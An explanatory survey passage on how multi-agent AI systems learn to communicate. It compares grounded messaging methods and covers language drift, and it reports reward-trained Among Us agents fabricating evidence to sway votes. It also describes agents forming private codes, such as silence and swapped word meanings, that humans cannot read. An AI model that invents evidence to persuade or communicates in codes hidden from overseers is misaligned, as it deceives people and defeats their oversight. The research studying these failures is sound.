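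The researchers compared LAMARL with silent agents and three kinds of agent that send lists of numbers, including their own version of LangGround. The five tasks were two predator chases, a foraging game with coloured gems, and two games in which agents had to find landmarks of the right colour. LAMARL finished ahead in all five and learned faster in three. Its messages averaged 1.19 words, whereas the other communicating agents sent two or four decimal numbers.

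Some of this success is due to the oracle, because Toquebiau and colleagues limited each vocabulary to what mattered for the task. Agents that invented their own code had to discover that the prey's location was worth mentioning.

### Lessons that help silent agents

LAMARL also uses errors in the language lessons to adjust the part of the network that processes what the agent sees. The researchers suspected that this improved the agents' behaviour even without communication, and tested this in the prey task by varying the lessons and messages separately.

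Agents that took the language lessons but could not send messages did better than silent agents without lessons. When the oracle wrote every message, agents that had also learned the language made better use of the messages and did better than those that had not. Agents that wrote their own messages did about as well as those given the oracle's perfect ones, so their writing was good enough for the task.

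Another group sent each other their raw observations, which contain everything in the oracle's descriptions and more, but did worse than every group that used language. Extra information does not always help a learner, because the learner has to work out which parts matter.

These results show that learning to describe the scene helps an agent act, but the description may not need to be in words. "Prey North East" is also a label for the most important fact in the scene, so training the agents to predict the prey's direction as a number might have helped as much. The experiment did not test this.

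### Teams mixed from separate runs

LAMARL agents from different training runs have learned the same words from the same oracle, so they should be able to understand one another. To test this, Toquebiau and colleagues put agents from one or more runs into teams of four for the prey task. They labeled each team with four letters, one per agent, where each letter stands for a training run. All four agents in AAAA trained together, AAAB has one agent from a different run, AABB and AABC are more mixed, and every agent in ABCD comes from a different run. Each arrangement played 25,000 episodes.

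LAMARL had the highest success rate in every arrangement, and its rate fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed. The rate fell much more for agents with invented codes and hardly changed for silent agents. This pattern is consistent with misunderstood messages causing most of the decline, though teams that communicate may also develop shared habits of movement that newcomers lack.

Surprisingly, the researchers' version of LangGround lost about as much performance as the agents with invented codes, even though it had been trained to produce messages that resemble embedded language. They concluded that this kind of grounding is not enough to keep separately trained teams compatible. Li and colleagues, however, had presented their own mixed-team results as evidence that LangGround works with unfamiliar partners.

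Li and colleagues never paired LangGround agents from separate runs, and their GPT-4 partner read translated sentences, whereas agents in the later experiment read one another's numbers directly. Translation to the nearest sentence can remove small errors, because every message close enough to "prey north" becomes the same words. Without translation, a listener receives the exact numbers, including any quirks that its own training partners did not have.

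The later version of LangGround also used messages of 4 numbers instead of 256, and its targets came from a language encoder that the researchers had trained themselves instead of a large commercial embedding model. Four numbers leave little room to distinguish many descriptions, and in the researchers' plot, the messages for different directions overlapped heavily. The encoder could matter even more than the message size. If each run used its own encoder, "north" could correspond to different numbers in each run, and the teams would have had private codes from the start.

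The finding may therefore apply to a reduced version of LangGround and not the original. But the original evidence is also weak, because LangGround and an invented code performed similarly when GPT-4 joined the team. Running the full 256-number version, with one fixed embedding model, through the AAAA to ABCD test would do much to settle the question.

LAMARL's result is limited because the agents in an ABCD team, though trained separately, shared an architecture, a vocabulary and an oracle that always described the same scene in the same way. Agents from another developer might use "upper right" for "north east", or leave out information that these agents were trained to receive.

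### Shorter messages

LangGround sends a list of 256 numbers at every step. At 32 bits per number, each message takes 8,192 bits, far more than the sentence it stands for. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, reduced the message to 32 bits with a method called GLC. They describe the problem as a three-way trade-off between doing the task well, keeping messages short and keeping them readable.

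A GLC agent compresses its observation into a few discrete symbols. One part of training checks that a network can reconstruct the observation from the symbols, which stops the compression from throwing away too much. Another maps the symbols to 256 numbers and pulls them towards GPT-4's sentences, using the same cosine measure as LangGround. A further loss brings together the messages that different agents send within a few steps of each other in the same episode, and pushes them away from messages in other episodes. This is meant to give teammates a common code. The total is

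$$L = L_{policy} + \lambda_A L_{align} + \lambda_R L_{recon} + \lambda_C L_{contra}.$$

The link to English depended almost entirely on the alignment term. In the prey task with no vision, removing the term lowered cosine similarity from 0.87 to 0.06 and BLEU from 0.65 to 0.04. The team also needed 10.9 steps instead of 9.1, so making the messages readable did not hurt performance on the task.

Du and colleagues also tried raising the weight on reconstruction during training, intending agents to find useful meanings first and then compress them. Episodes shortened from 9.6 steps to 8.7, and BLEU fell from 0.65 to 0.62. They call the resulting protocol more compressed because the total number of bits also fell. However, both versions sent 32 bits per step, so the whole saving came from shorter episodes.

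GLC's advantage grew on larger maps. With ten predators and four prey on a twenty-by-twenty grid, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 for aeComm and 40 for LangGround. The second-place method, aeComm, uses an invented code, which suggests that much of the benefit came from short, discrete messages.

Du and colleagues repeated the test with two trained agents and one GPT-4 agent, again as a substitute for a person. GLC's mixed teams took 7.9, 14.2 and 18.7 steps in the three tasks, fewer than any other mixed team. In search and rescue, they were faster than aeComm's teams, whereas LangGround's had been slower. But GLC's lead there was only 1.6 steps, and the spreads are again large, at 7.3 steps for GLC and 9.1 for aeComm.

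The baseline figures also warrant some caution. The LangGround figures match the 2024 results almost exactly, including the standard deviations, so they add little independent evidence about LangGround. The silent agents' teams average 20.21 steps, which is above the task's limit of 20.

### Vectors or words?

A builder who wants small agents to talk to people can have them use either words or language-aligned vectors (lists of numbers). The choice affects speaking and listening differently.

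Words have a clear advantage for speaking. When a LAMARL agent writes "Prey North", a person and another agent receive the same message. When a LangGround agent sends 256 numbers, its teammates receive all of them, but a person receives only the nearest stored sentence. Two vectors can translate into the same sentence yet cause teammates to act differently, so a person reading the translations could miss part of the conversation. Far less can be lost this way with GLC, but people still need its messages looked up in a list of stored phrases.

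The lookup also limits the agents to sentences that GPT-4 wrote while playing. A LAMARL agent can combine words in new ways, but its vocabulary has at most eleven words.

Vectors are more flexible for listening because an embedding model accepts any English sentence. A partner can say "the prey is up in the corner" without knowing the agents' preferred wording, whereas a reader trained only on LAMARL's six words has no entry for "corner".

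Toquebiau and colleagues inserted messages by hand, telling trained agents in an empty environment that there was prey to the north, south, east or west, and measured how the probabilities of the agents' moves changed. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named, though the effect was less clear for "west" because they already tended to go left when they received no message. Toquebiau and colleagues present this as evidence that people could interact with the agents. The test shows that the words influence behaviour in the right way, but it had no human participants, and all four messages used wording that the agents had trained on.

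Newer work tries to help small agents understand freely worded messages. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train an encoder on varied messages from language-model agents. The encoder turns each message into a short list of numbers for a small agent to act on. Their agents could interpret phrasings that had not appeared in training. The small network still chooses the actions, which avoids the delay of running a large language model at every step.

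It is easier for an agent to understand a new phrasing than to answer it. A person who hears "Prey North" may want to ask how far away the prey is, or whether the agent is sure, but LAMARL's vocabulary has no words for answering either question.

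## Training a language model to speak and listen by reward

The third option is to start with a large language model, which has already learned English by predicting text and, unlike LAMARL's agents, is not short of words. Training by reward can then teach it two skills that predicting text does not, which are choosing the observations a teammate needs and judging how much to adjust its beliefs when a teammate speaks.

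Sarkar and colleagues tried this in their text version of Among Us, without any human dialogue from the game. They used RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. RWKV processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has a fixed-size memory, so a token late in a game needs no more computation than one at the start. This mattered because one player's record of a game was often tens of thousands of tokens long. Each model took less than 48 hours to train on a single graphics card.

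### Who knows what

In training, four crewmates and one imposter move around a grid of three to six rooms. The imposter knows everyone's role, and each crewmate knows only its own. At every step, each player receives a description in English of which room it is in, who else is there, who is coming or going, and what actions it can take. A crewmate working on a task looks the same to other players as one standing still, so the imposter can pretend to work.

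In each discussion, every living player speaks twice, in random order, using up to 20 tokens per turn. The player with the most votes is then ejected, unless there is a tie. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing all their tasks, and the imposter wins when only one crewmate is left.

In the earlier games with animals and photographs, one player knew the answer and the other needed it. In this game, perhaps no crewmate knows it. One may have seen the killing, another only Player Green walking away from the room, and a third may have been busy with a task, so every crewmate has to both speak and listen.

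Before the discussion and between messages, the program prompts each living crewmate for the vote it would cast at that moment and records the probability the model gives to each player. These surveys do not affect the game, but two of the four training signals depend on them.

### Four training signals

The first signal is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, along with rewards for completing tasks. This signal gives little information about any single message, because a crewmate can argue well and vote correctly but still lose when the others vote badly. To keep the messages in English, the researchers added a penalty that grows when the trained model assigns high probability to tokens that the original RWKV rates as improbable. The penalty concerns only wording, so a false sentence in ordinary English can receive as small a penalty as a true one.

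The second signal trains listening. Each time the program surveys a crewmate, the crewmate incurs the loss

$$L_L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau),$$

where $q$ is a vote for the true imposter, $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen, done and heard so far, and $\pi(q \mid \tau)$ is the probability it gives to that vote. A crewmate that gives the imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The program can work this out because it knows who the imposter is. Eccles and colleagues' listening objective favoured any reaction to a message, whereas this loss favours only reactions that bring the listener closer to the truth.

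The third signal trains speaking. The program adds up the living crewmates' beliefs in the true imposter,

$$B_t = \sum_k \pi_k(q \mid \tau_k),$$

and rewards the speaker with the change since the previous survey, $B_t - B_{t'}$. Suppose Green is the imposter and has killed one crewmate. One of the three survivors says that Green was leaving the room where the body lay, and the survivors' beliefs change as follows.

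| Crewmate | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 1.50 | +0.75 |

The speaker earns a reward of 0.75. If another crewmate then casts suspicion on Yellow and the sum falls from 1.50 to 1.10, that crewmate loses 0.40. A message that doesn't change anyone's beliefs earns zero.

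The speaker does not know who the imposter is, so it has to learn which kinds of message tend to move its teammates' beliefs toward the true imposter. Crewmates act independently during play, but training them requires access to their teammates' beliefs. This is much less access than DIAL needs, because DIAL passes errors back through the listener's network. Surveying teammates about their beliefs requires only their answers, which a person could in principle give.

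The fourth signal, called the world-modelling loss, trains the model to predict the next observation the game program will send. This helps RWKV's memory retain information that matters in the game, and it continues to train the model to produce ordinary sentences about rooms and players.

The complete loss is

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda_L L_L - \lambda_S r^s + \lambda_{WM} L_{WM},$$

where $L_{RL}$ combines the game reward with the language penalty, $r^s$ is the speaking reward, $L_{WM}$ is the world-modelling loss and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The imposter trains on the result of the game and on the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so it gains by lowering the crewmates' belief in the truth.

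### Most of the gain came from listening

The main test used five players, four rooms and four tasks per crewmate. A fixed model, trained only with the listening loss, controlled the imposter and one crewmate.

Crewmates using the original RWKV model won less than 20 per cent of games, as did those using a version with 7 billion parameters. Crewmates trained on the game reward alone won significantly more often than either. Adding the listening loss greatly increased the win rate, and adding the speaking reward increased it slightly more. The full method won twice as often as training on the game reward alone.

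The original model identified the imposter with 20 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing among five players. Training with the listening loss alone raised this to 62 per cent. When Sarkar and colleagues took a model that had already learned to identify imposters and trained it on the game reward alone, it soon went back to spreading its votes evenly.

The researchers found that models often shared their suspicions even without a speaking reward, so a better listener could benefit from these messages without any training in speaking. The results are consistent with this, but the experiment does not cleanly separate the contributions of speaking and listening, because no version had the speaking reward without the listening loss. To keep training stable, the weight on listening was also set to 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward and 3.0 in the full method, so some of the last small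 gain may come from more training in listening.

A fixed imposter is also an easy opponent, because crewmates can learn its habits. The researchers next let both sides keep training, each against earlier versions of the other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent, depending on the training run, so their methods still worked against imposters trained against them.

### Winning by saying nothing

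When all the crewmates trained together, some teams won nearly every game without talking. Each crewmate produced a blank line on its turn, so only the imposter spoke, and the team voted out whoever spoke. Crewmates also learned to stay in the starting room as a group, where they would witness any murder and could eject the first player to leave.

These are conventions, like "swerve right". They fail if the imposter learns to keep quiet, or if one crewmate does not know the rule. For example, a person who joined a silent team and reported a murder would look like the imposter.

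To fix this, the researchers froze one crewmate, meaning they stopped training it. They used the listening-only model, which kept talking whatever the others learned, so a team that ejected every speaker would eject one of its own. The frozen crewmate is a simple but limited stand-in for a stranger, because it comes from the same RWKV model as its teammates and they train with it throughout. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to a pair, training a speaker by how well a frozen listener answers questions from the speaker's summaries. The listener cannot adapt to new meanings, so the speaker gains nothing by inventing them.

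Two other failures affected the models' language. When the penalty for departing from RWKV's English was too weak, the models produced random tokens after a few rounds of training and stopped improving at the game. The models also began to insert action tokens, such as the one for moving north, into discussions, because training had made those tokens more likely during play. The world-modelling loss was the most effective remedy the researchers found.

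Similar problems also occur in larger models and outside this game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on games of cooperation and betrayal drifted in some runs until they no longer followed the required format. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) links drift in leading reasoning models to their training by reward.

### Made-up evidence

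The trained crewmates were more direct than the original model, which tended to role-play and imagine details outside the game. They often accused a player by name, and naming someone generally made the others more likely to vote against them. They also gave evidence, such as having seen somebody leave the room where the body was.

Some of this evidence was false. In one published game, Green accused Red of killing Blue, who was alive and spoke next. The group ejected Red, who really was the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues report that crewmates often made things up and said whatever would convince the others.

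The speaking reward allows this because it depends only on whether beliefs moved towards the true imposter. In the example above, the speaker earns 0.75 whether it saw Green leaving or invented the sighting. It loses reward if it invents evidence against an innocent player, so it does best by making its case as convincing as possible when its suspicion is probably right.

Models that train together may cope with this quite well. If crewmates say "I saw Red do it" whenever they suspect Red, the listening loss can teach their teammates how much to trust that claim. Among them, "I saw" would then mean "I suspect", although the grammar and vocabulary would still be ordinary English. A newcomer would take the sentence literally and believe there was a witness.

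The researchers could not tell whether the false statements came from small models' poor recall or would persist in larger ones. They called the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and recommended work on training models to be truthful.

The imposters learned to accuse others in return and to imitate the crewmates, which made the way a player talked poor evidence of its role. In one game a crewmate said that the other crewmates were suspicious of Blue, the imposter. Blue later repeated the sentence with Pink's name in place of its own. Even untrained imposters imitated crewmates to some extent, probably because language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support what others claimed, and some ended up helping the imposter.

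No people took part in any of these tests, although the abstract lists coordination with humans as a benefit. An appendix on broader impacts adds only that natural language could help teams of humans and AI agents work more smoothly. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that copies of one small model can learn through reward to discuss a game usefully with each other and with a related model with frozen weights.

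### Keeping reward away from the messages

An earlier method avoids these problems by never rewarding messages. In *Verco*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained two agents to make salads in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Each agent saw only the five-by-five area around it in a seven-by-seven kitchen.

GPT-4 first received both agents' observations and wrote a message of at most ten words for each agent to send. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, then learned to write these messages from only one agent's observation. Next, the researchers froze the part of the model that wrote messages and used the game's reward to train only the part that chose actions. Each part was a separate set of small adjustments to the same underlying model, so training one did not change the other.

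GPT-4's wider view helped it write complementary messages. In one example, Alice tells Bob to fetch the tomato, and Bob tells Alice to fetch the bowl. Language-model agents that could not communicate both went for the tomato and got in each other's way. Verco's agents also earned more reward and finished sooner.

Because the messages are frozen, the reward cannot make them drift from English or encourage lies, but it also cannot improve them, so a message that turns out to be useless stays in use. The smaller model is also trained to imitate a teacher that had more information. If the right message depended on something only Bob could see, Alice's model lacks the information to choose it reliably.

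### Which message earned the reward?

Most later researchers do reward dialogue, and have focused on working out which messages deserve the credit. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses one of the simplest schemes. A model holds four complete conversations from the same starting point, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Every token in a conversation receives the same credit, so if the model asked one useful question and one redundant one, training strengthens or weakens both equally. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) spreads the final reward back over the conversation and gives later turns more weight, which helps only if those turns mattered more.

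Other researchers score the discussion itself. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and Guo (2025) had several language models answer a question separately and then discuss it. A verifier rewarded correct answers, with extra credit for discussion that corrected or persuaded other models. The models learned to collaborate effectively when trained together, but not when trained one at a time. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) describes training two models together with separate rewards, one that talks to the user and one that gives that model feedback.

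A change in belief can also be used to reward good questions. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), a model plays Twenty Questions and earns $\log(b_t / b_{t-1})$ after each turn, where $b_t$ is the probability it gives to the hidden answer. This rewards the model for what it learns itself, unlike the method of Sarkar and colleagues, which rewards a speaker for what the crew learns.

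### Paying only for supported facts

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, directly addressed the problem of invented evidence. In their training game, two to four agents try to choose the option with the highest total rating out of four. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language.

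After each message, a program extracts the ratings it reports. It then calculates the probability that an ideal reasoner with each listener's information would give to the correct option, before and after hearing the message. The message's value is

$$\sum_j \log_2 \frac{P_j^{\text{after}}}{P_j^{\text{before}}},$$

where $P_j$ is that probability for listener $j$. If two listeners each go from a probability of 1/4 to 1/2, the message is worth two bits.

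Applied to all three beliefs in the Among Us example, this measure gives 3 bits. But it can rank messages differently from the speaking reward. Raising one listener's belief from 0.01 to 0.02 is worth one bit, as is raising it from 0.5 to 1, whereas the speaking reward would be 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

A more important difference is that the speaking reward uses the listeners' actual beliefs rather than an ideal reasoner's, so it rewards any phrasing that sways them. An ideal reasoner responds only to the ratings, so stating them more dramatically would not increase a reward based on its beliefs.

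The speaker receives a positive reward for reporting a rating only if the rating is true and the speaker either saw it or heard it from a teammate. The program gives no reward for a correct guess and penalizes a fabricated rating. Honest reports can still mislead for a while, for example when the best option's one poor rating is reported first. The program therefore never gives a negative information reward for a supported report, although it deducts a small fixed amount for every report to discourage repetition.

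The method, called CoSIR, also rewards asking and listening. A question earns the value a truthful answer would have, whether or not anyone answers. To check listening, agents privately choose an option and add up the ratings they know. To compare messages fairly, the program samples 16 possible messages at each turn, scores them all and picks one at random to continue the conversation.

Chen and colleagues trained three models this way, in teams made up of copies of the same model. They then tested the models on seven kinds of collaborative task that were not used in training. The table gives the average score across the seven tasks, out of 100.

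| Model | Before training | Trained on final outcome only | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Rewarding individual messages gave each model an advantage of about three points over outcome-only training. The gain is modest, but the comparison is good evidence for the method because both approaches used the same game and starting models. After training, Qwen3-8B shared 74.3 per cent of its private facts in one task, up from 68.5. Across the three models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3 to 22.8 per cent. The share in which an agent withheld information hardly changed.

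It is less clear whether the honesty carried over, because the failures the researchers counted did not include a category for invented facts. The reward would also be hard to extend to open-ended tasks, because it relies on a table in which the program can look up every claim. No such table exists for a conversation about why a bridge is unsafe.

The listening loss in Among Us has a similar limitation, since it requires knowing who the imposter is. *EpiAgent* (2026) avoids this by having agents guess what another player privately knows and rewarding them when the guess helps predict what they observe next. For example, a guess about an opponent's hidden card is better if it makes the opponent's next bet less surprising. In tests on bargaining and a simple form of poker, these agents did better than agents trained by reward without an explicit step for forming beliefs. However, this reward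 cannot distinguish between guesses that predict the same behaviour equally well.

### Back to hidden roles

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on six games like Among Us. They first trained a single player with a reward based only on whether it won or lost, and the results were erratic. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38.

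The Assassin in Avalon, a game of secret good and evil teams, was an exception. This role can win at the end by identifying one opponent, Merlin, so its result depends heavily on a single inference. Its win rate rose steadily while its messages got shorter, often becoming brief agreement. As with the silent crewmates, rewarding only the result trained the model to do well without saying much.

Training worked better with separate rewards for identifying which side other players were on and for influencing them. For the first, a model inferred each player's side from a transcript. Training raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from about 55 to 78 per cent in Avalon. For the second, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after hearing the trained model's message, and the model earned reward when the vote went in the intended direction.

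Trying to influence other players can hurt a team if its judgement is poor. In a test with instructions but no training, Qwen3-4B's team won 21 per cent of Werewolf games. Telling the players to plan how to influence others lowered this to 12 per cent, but also telling them to track who was probably a werewolf raised it to 34 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion can spread a mistaken suspicion through the group. They also warn that rewarding persuasion may make a model more influential without making people's beliefs more accurate.

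Finally, they trained one model to play every member of a team, with rewards for both reading and influence. Its win rate rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 per cent in Avalon. These gains are much larger than those from rewarding wins alone, but the new rewards may not account for all of the improvement, because only one player at a time was trained in the earlier runs.

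The trained Werewolf team also beat werewolves played by nine other models, with win rates from 72 per cent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 per cent against Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that its social skills transfer. But the trained model still played every villager, so only the werewolves were unfamiliar. A private habit that let the trained villagers recognise each other would also win games against unfamiliar werewolves, as silence did for the crewmates, but it would not help a villager played by anyone else.

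## Checking that words keep their meaning

A private habit is hard to notice when the messages are in plain English. Suppose a scout can see which of two corridors leads to an exit, and a runner who can't see this has to pick one. The scout sends either "The exit is on the left" or "The exit is on the right". During training, "left" and "right" have swapped meanings, so the scout sends "left" when the exit is on the right, and the runner goes right. The pair finds the exit every time, and their messages are fluent English. An English speaker who replaced the runner would pick the wrong corridor every time.

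To catch this, a builder has to check separately whether the message is well-formed, whether it describes what the sender observed, and whether the receiver acts on that description.

### A test for each question

For the first question, the builder can take a reference language model that had no part in the training and average the log-probability it gives to each word of the message:

$$F(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{\text{ref}}(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}).$$

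Garbled text scores far below ordinary sentences. The swapped pair passes easily, because both of its sentences are common English wherever the exit is.

For the second, the builder compares each message with a log of what the sender observed at that moment. A game program can record this exactly. For photographs, researchers use captions written by people, or a separately trained model that scores how well a sentence fits a picture. None of the swapped scout's messages match the log. Random messages would match about half the time, so this result suggests a consistent code. But the comparison cannot show why a message is wrong, because a perception error, a private meaning and a lie can all produce the same mismatch.

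For the third, the builder holds the receiver's own observation $o$ fixed, replaces the message $m$ with another message $m'$, and measures how far the probabilities of the receiver's actions move:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid o, m) - \pi(a \mid o, m')\right|.$$

$D$ is 0 if the replacement makes no difference and 1 if the receiver always acts differently. The direction of the change matters as much as its size because the direction shows how the receiver interprets the words.

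| Pair | Fluent? | Messages match log | $D$ | Runner goes where the words point | Team's success | Success with an English-speaking runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | Yes | 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped words | Yes | 0% | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Runner ignores the scout | Yes | 100% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### Messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues found a real example of the case in the table's last row. In their matrix games, agents announced their moves to partners who ignored the messages. In each round, two agents saw new payoffs, exchanged messages and then moved at the same time. Researchers had often measured communication in such games by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next move. The agents seemed to be communicating by that measure.

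Lowe and colleagues then trained agents with a scrambled channel, which replaced every message with a random symbol. In the smallest games, speaker consistency was 0.20 with either channel, and the average reward was 1.43 with the working channel and 1.42 with the scrambled one. The messages matched the moves because the same layers of the network produced both. When each agent had a separate network for messages, consistency fell to 0.03. The messages were also redundant, since a second network could predict an agent's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

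Their alternative, the causal influence of communication, measures how changing the message within a single game affects the partner's choice. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, it stayed within 2 per cent of its minimum, the value for a message that has no effect.

Replies to different messages have to be compared within the same situation. For example, an agent may always announce its move truthfully to a partner whose best reply depends on payoffs that change every round. The partner uses every message, but over many rounds each reply follows each announcement equally often, so a simple correlation between messages and replies is zero.

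Removing the messages from a trained team can also give misleading results. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a blank message may hurt the receiver's performance even if the usual messages contained nothing useful. Substituting another message that the sender could plausibly have sent is safer. To find out whether the channel helps at all, Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second team from scratch without a channel.

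### Why reward permits a swap

As in Cat and Dog, a team scores the same if both partners swap the meanings of two words, so nothing in its score penalises a private meaning that they share. Suppose the scout uses "left" and "right" in their ordinary senses with probability $s$, and the runner interprets them in those senses with probability $l$. They find the exit when both use the ordinary senses or both use the swapped ones, so their expected score is

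$$S = sl + (1-s)(1-l).$$

With a newcomer who speaks English, $l$ is 1 and the score is simply $s$.

The formula also shows how a swap can become established. The score changes with $s$ at the rate $2l - 1$, so reward pushes the scout towards English while the runner usually understands "left" as left, and away from it once $l$ falls below one half. Agents that begin with good English are far from this threshold for common words, but much closer to it for words they have barely learned.

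### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three ways in which messages can move away from human language. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. Pragmatic drift is a gap between the interpretation the speaker relies on and the one a person would make.

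They studied all three in a game with cartoon scenes. A speaker described one of two similar pictures, and a listener had to pick it out. The speakers learned English from captions and the game from reward, in various combinations. The table gives the reference model's log-probability for the speakers' messages (closer to zero is more fluent) and how often the listener chose correctly. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

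| Speaker's training | Fluency | With training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | −442.0 | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for leaving English | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | −18.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Reward only for choosing among ready-made sentences | −10.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Reward only, invented symbols | – | 98% | 50% |

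The speaker trained on captions and then with reward showed severe structural drift, producing messages that began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". One of the other speakers showed semantic drift, using "tree" to mean the ground.

The speaker that worked best with people used a frozen captioning model, so training could not change its English. The model wrote 20 candidate sentences, and reward trained only a separate part that chose among them. This resembles Verco's frozen message-writer, except that reward can still improve the choice of what to mention. The method works only if at least one candidate is useful, and a general language model that knows less about the pictures might not supply one.

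Lazaridou and colleagues isolated pragmatic drift by letting a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the training partner scored 88 per cent and people scored 92. When reward also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's score rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88. The partner was clearly learning something that people were not, although chance could account for some of the small fall among people.

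In one case, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the partner chose correctly. The pair must have given the sentence some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was slightly darker. All three tests can miss this problem, because the message is fluent and matches the log, and the partner responds to it. An outside listener can reveal it. Replacing the message with a paraphrase might also reveal it, since a partner relying on a private signal may not recognise the signal in different words.

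### Two early remedies

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift in a translation game. One agent translated a French photo caption into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from ordinary translations. The first agent was then trained with a reward based on the probability the second gave to the correct German caption. Because the captions also existed in English, the researchers could check the first agent's English against them.

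They tried adding two rewards for the English message. One came from a language model and favoured fluent text. The other, called visual grounding, came from a model that matches sentences to photographs and favoured messages that fitted the original picture. The scores below are BLEU, from 0 to 100, with a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
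| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With visual grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Rewarding only the German improved the translation but reduced the quality of the English by more than half. In one run, the first agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the English caption had "child", and the second agent had learned to translate "punk" as the German word for "child". Lee and colleagues found no such substitutions when they used both extra rewards.

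Most of the improvement in the English came from the fluency models. Grounding added a modest one to two points to the English score with each of the four fluency models tested. Keeping the English close to ordinary English also improved the German, so the remedies did not reduce performance in this game. However, they required a picture for every training message, which a builder will not have for most conversations.

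Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a method that needed no pictures. It starts from an agent that has learned English, called the student, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the game's reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many situations.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, and let its listener adjust.

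Imitation is limited so that regular patterns, which are easier to learn, are meant to pass through while quirks are filtered out. In the same translation game, training with reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Mixing lessons with play could protect the English slightly better, but the German score was then 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

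When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued training with reward alone, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving. The procedure also helped fluency more than meaning. The messages scored as more fluent under a reference model than before training, but a separate model was no better at matching them to the right photographs. Imitation would probably not repair the scout and runner's language either, because a consistent swap of "left" and "right" is as regular as English and the student would copy it. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), from the same group, adds training on human text to the procedure, which gives the student an outside source of meaning.

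### Do newer models stay readable?

Much of the recent evidence concerns the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, since reward often depends only on the answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller proved that training with such a reward sets no upper limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language. Supervised training limits this drift because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed body of text.

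Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This does not prove that the most capable models must become unreadable, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working. The highest-scoring model gives all its probability to one answer, which makes the measured drift infinite even if the working is in perfect English. They accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if the same working now leads to a different answer, its meaning has changed.

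The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Other models read part of the working, without seeing the problem, and guessed what answer the first model would give. For Llama and Gemma, the working written by reward-trained models was harder to follow than that written by supervised ones, even when the two were about equally accurate. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. The test does not measure English alone, because working that leaves more of the arithmetic until the end would also score badly. But one Llama model did confuse the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, a change of meaning that a fluency score could miss.

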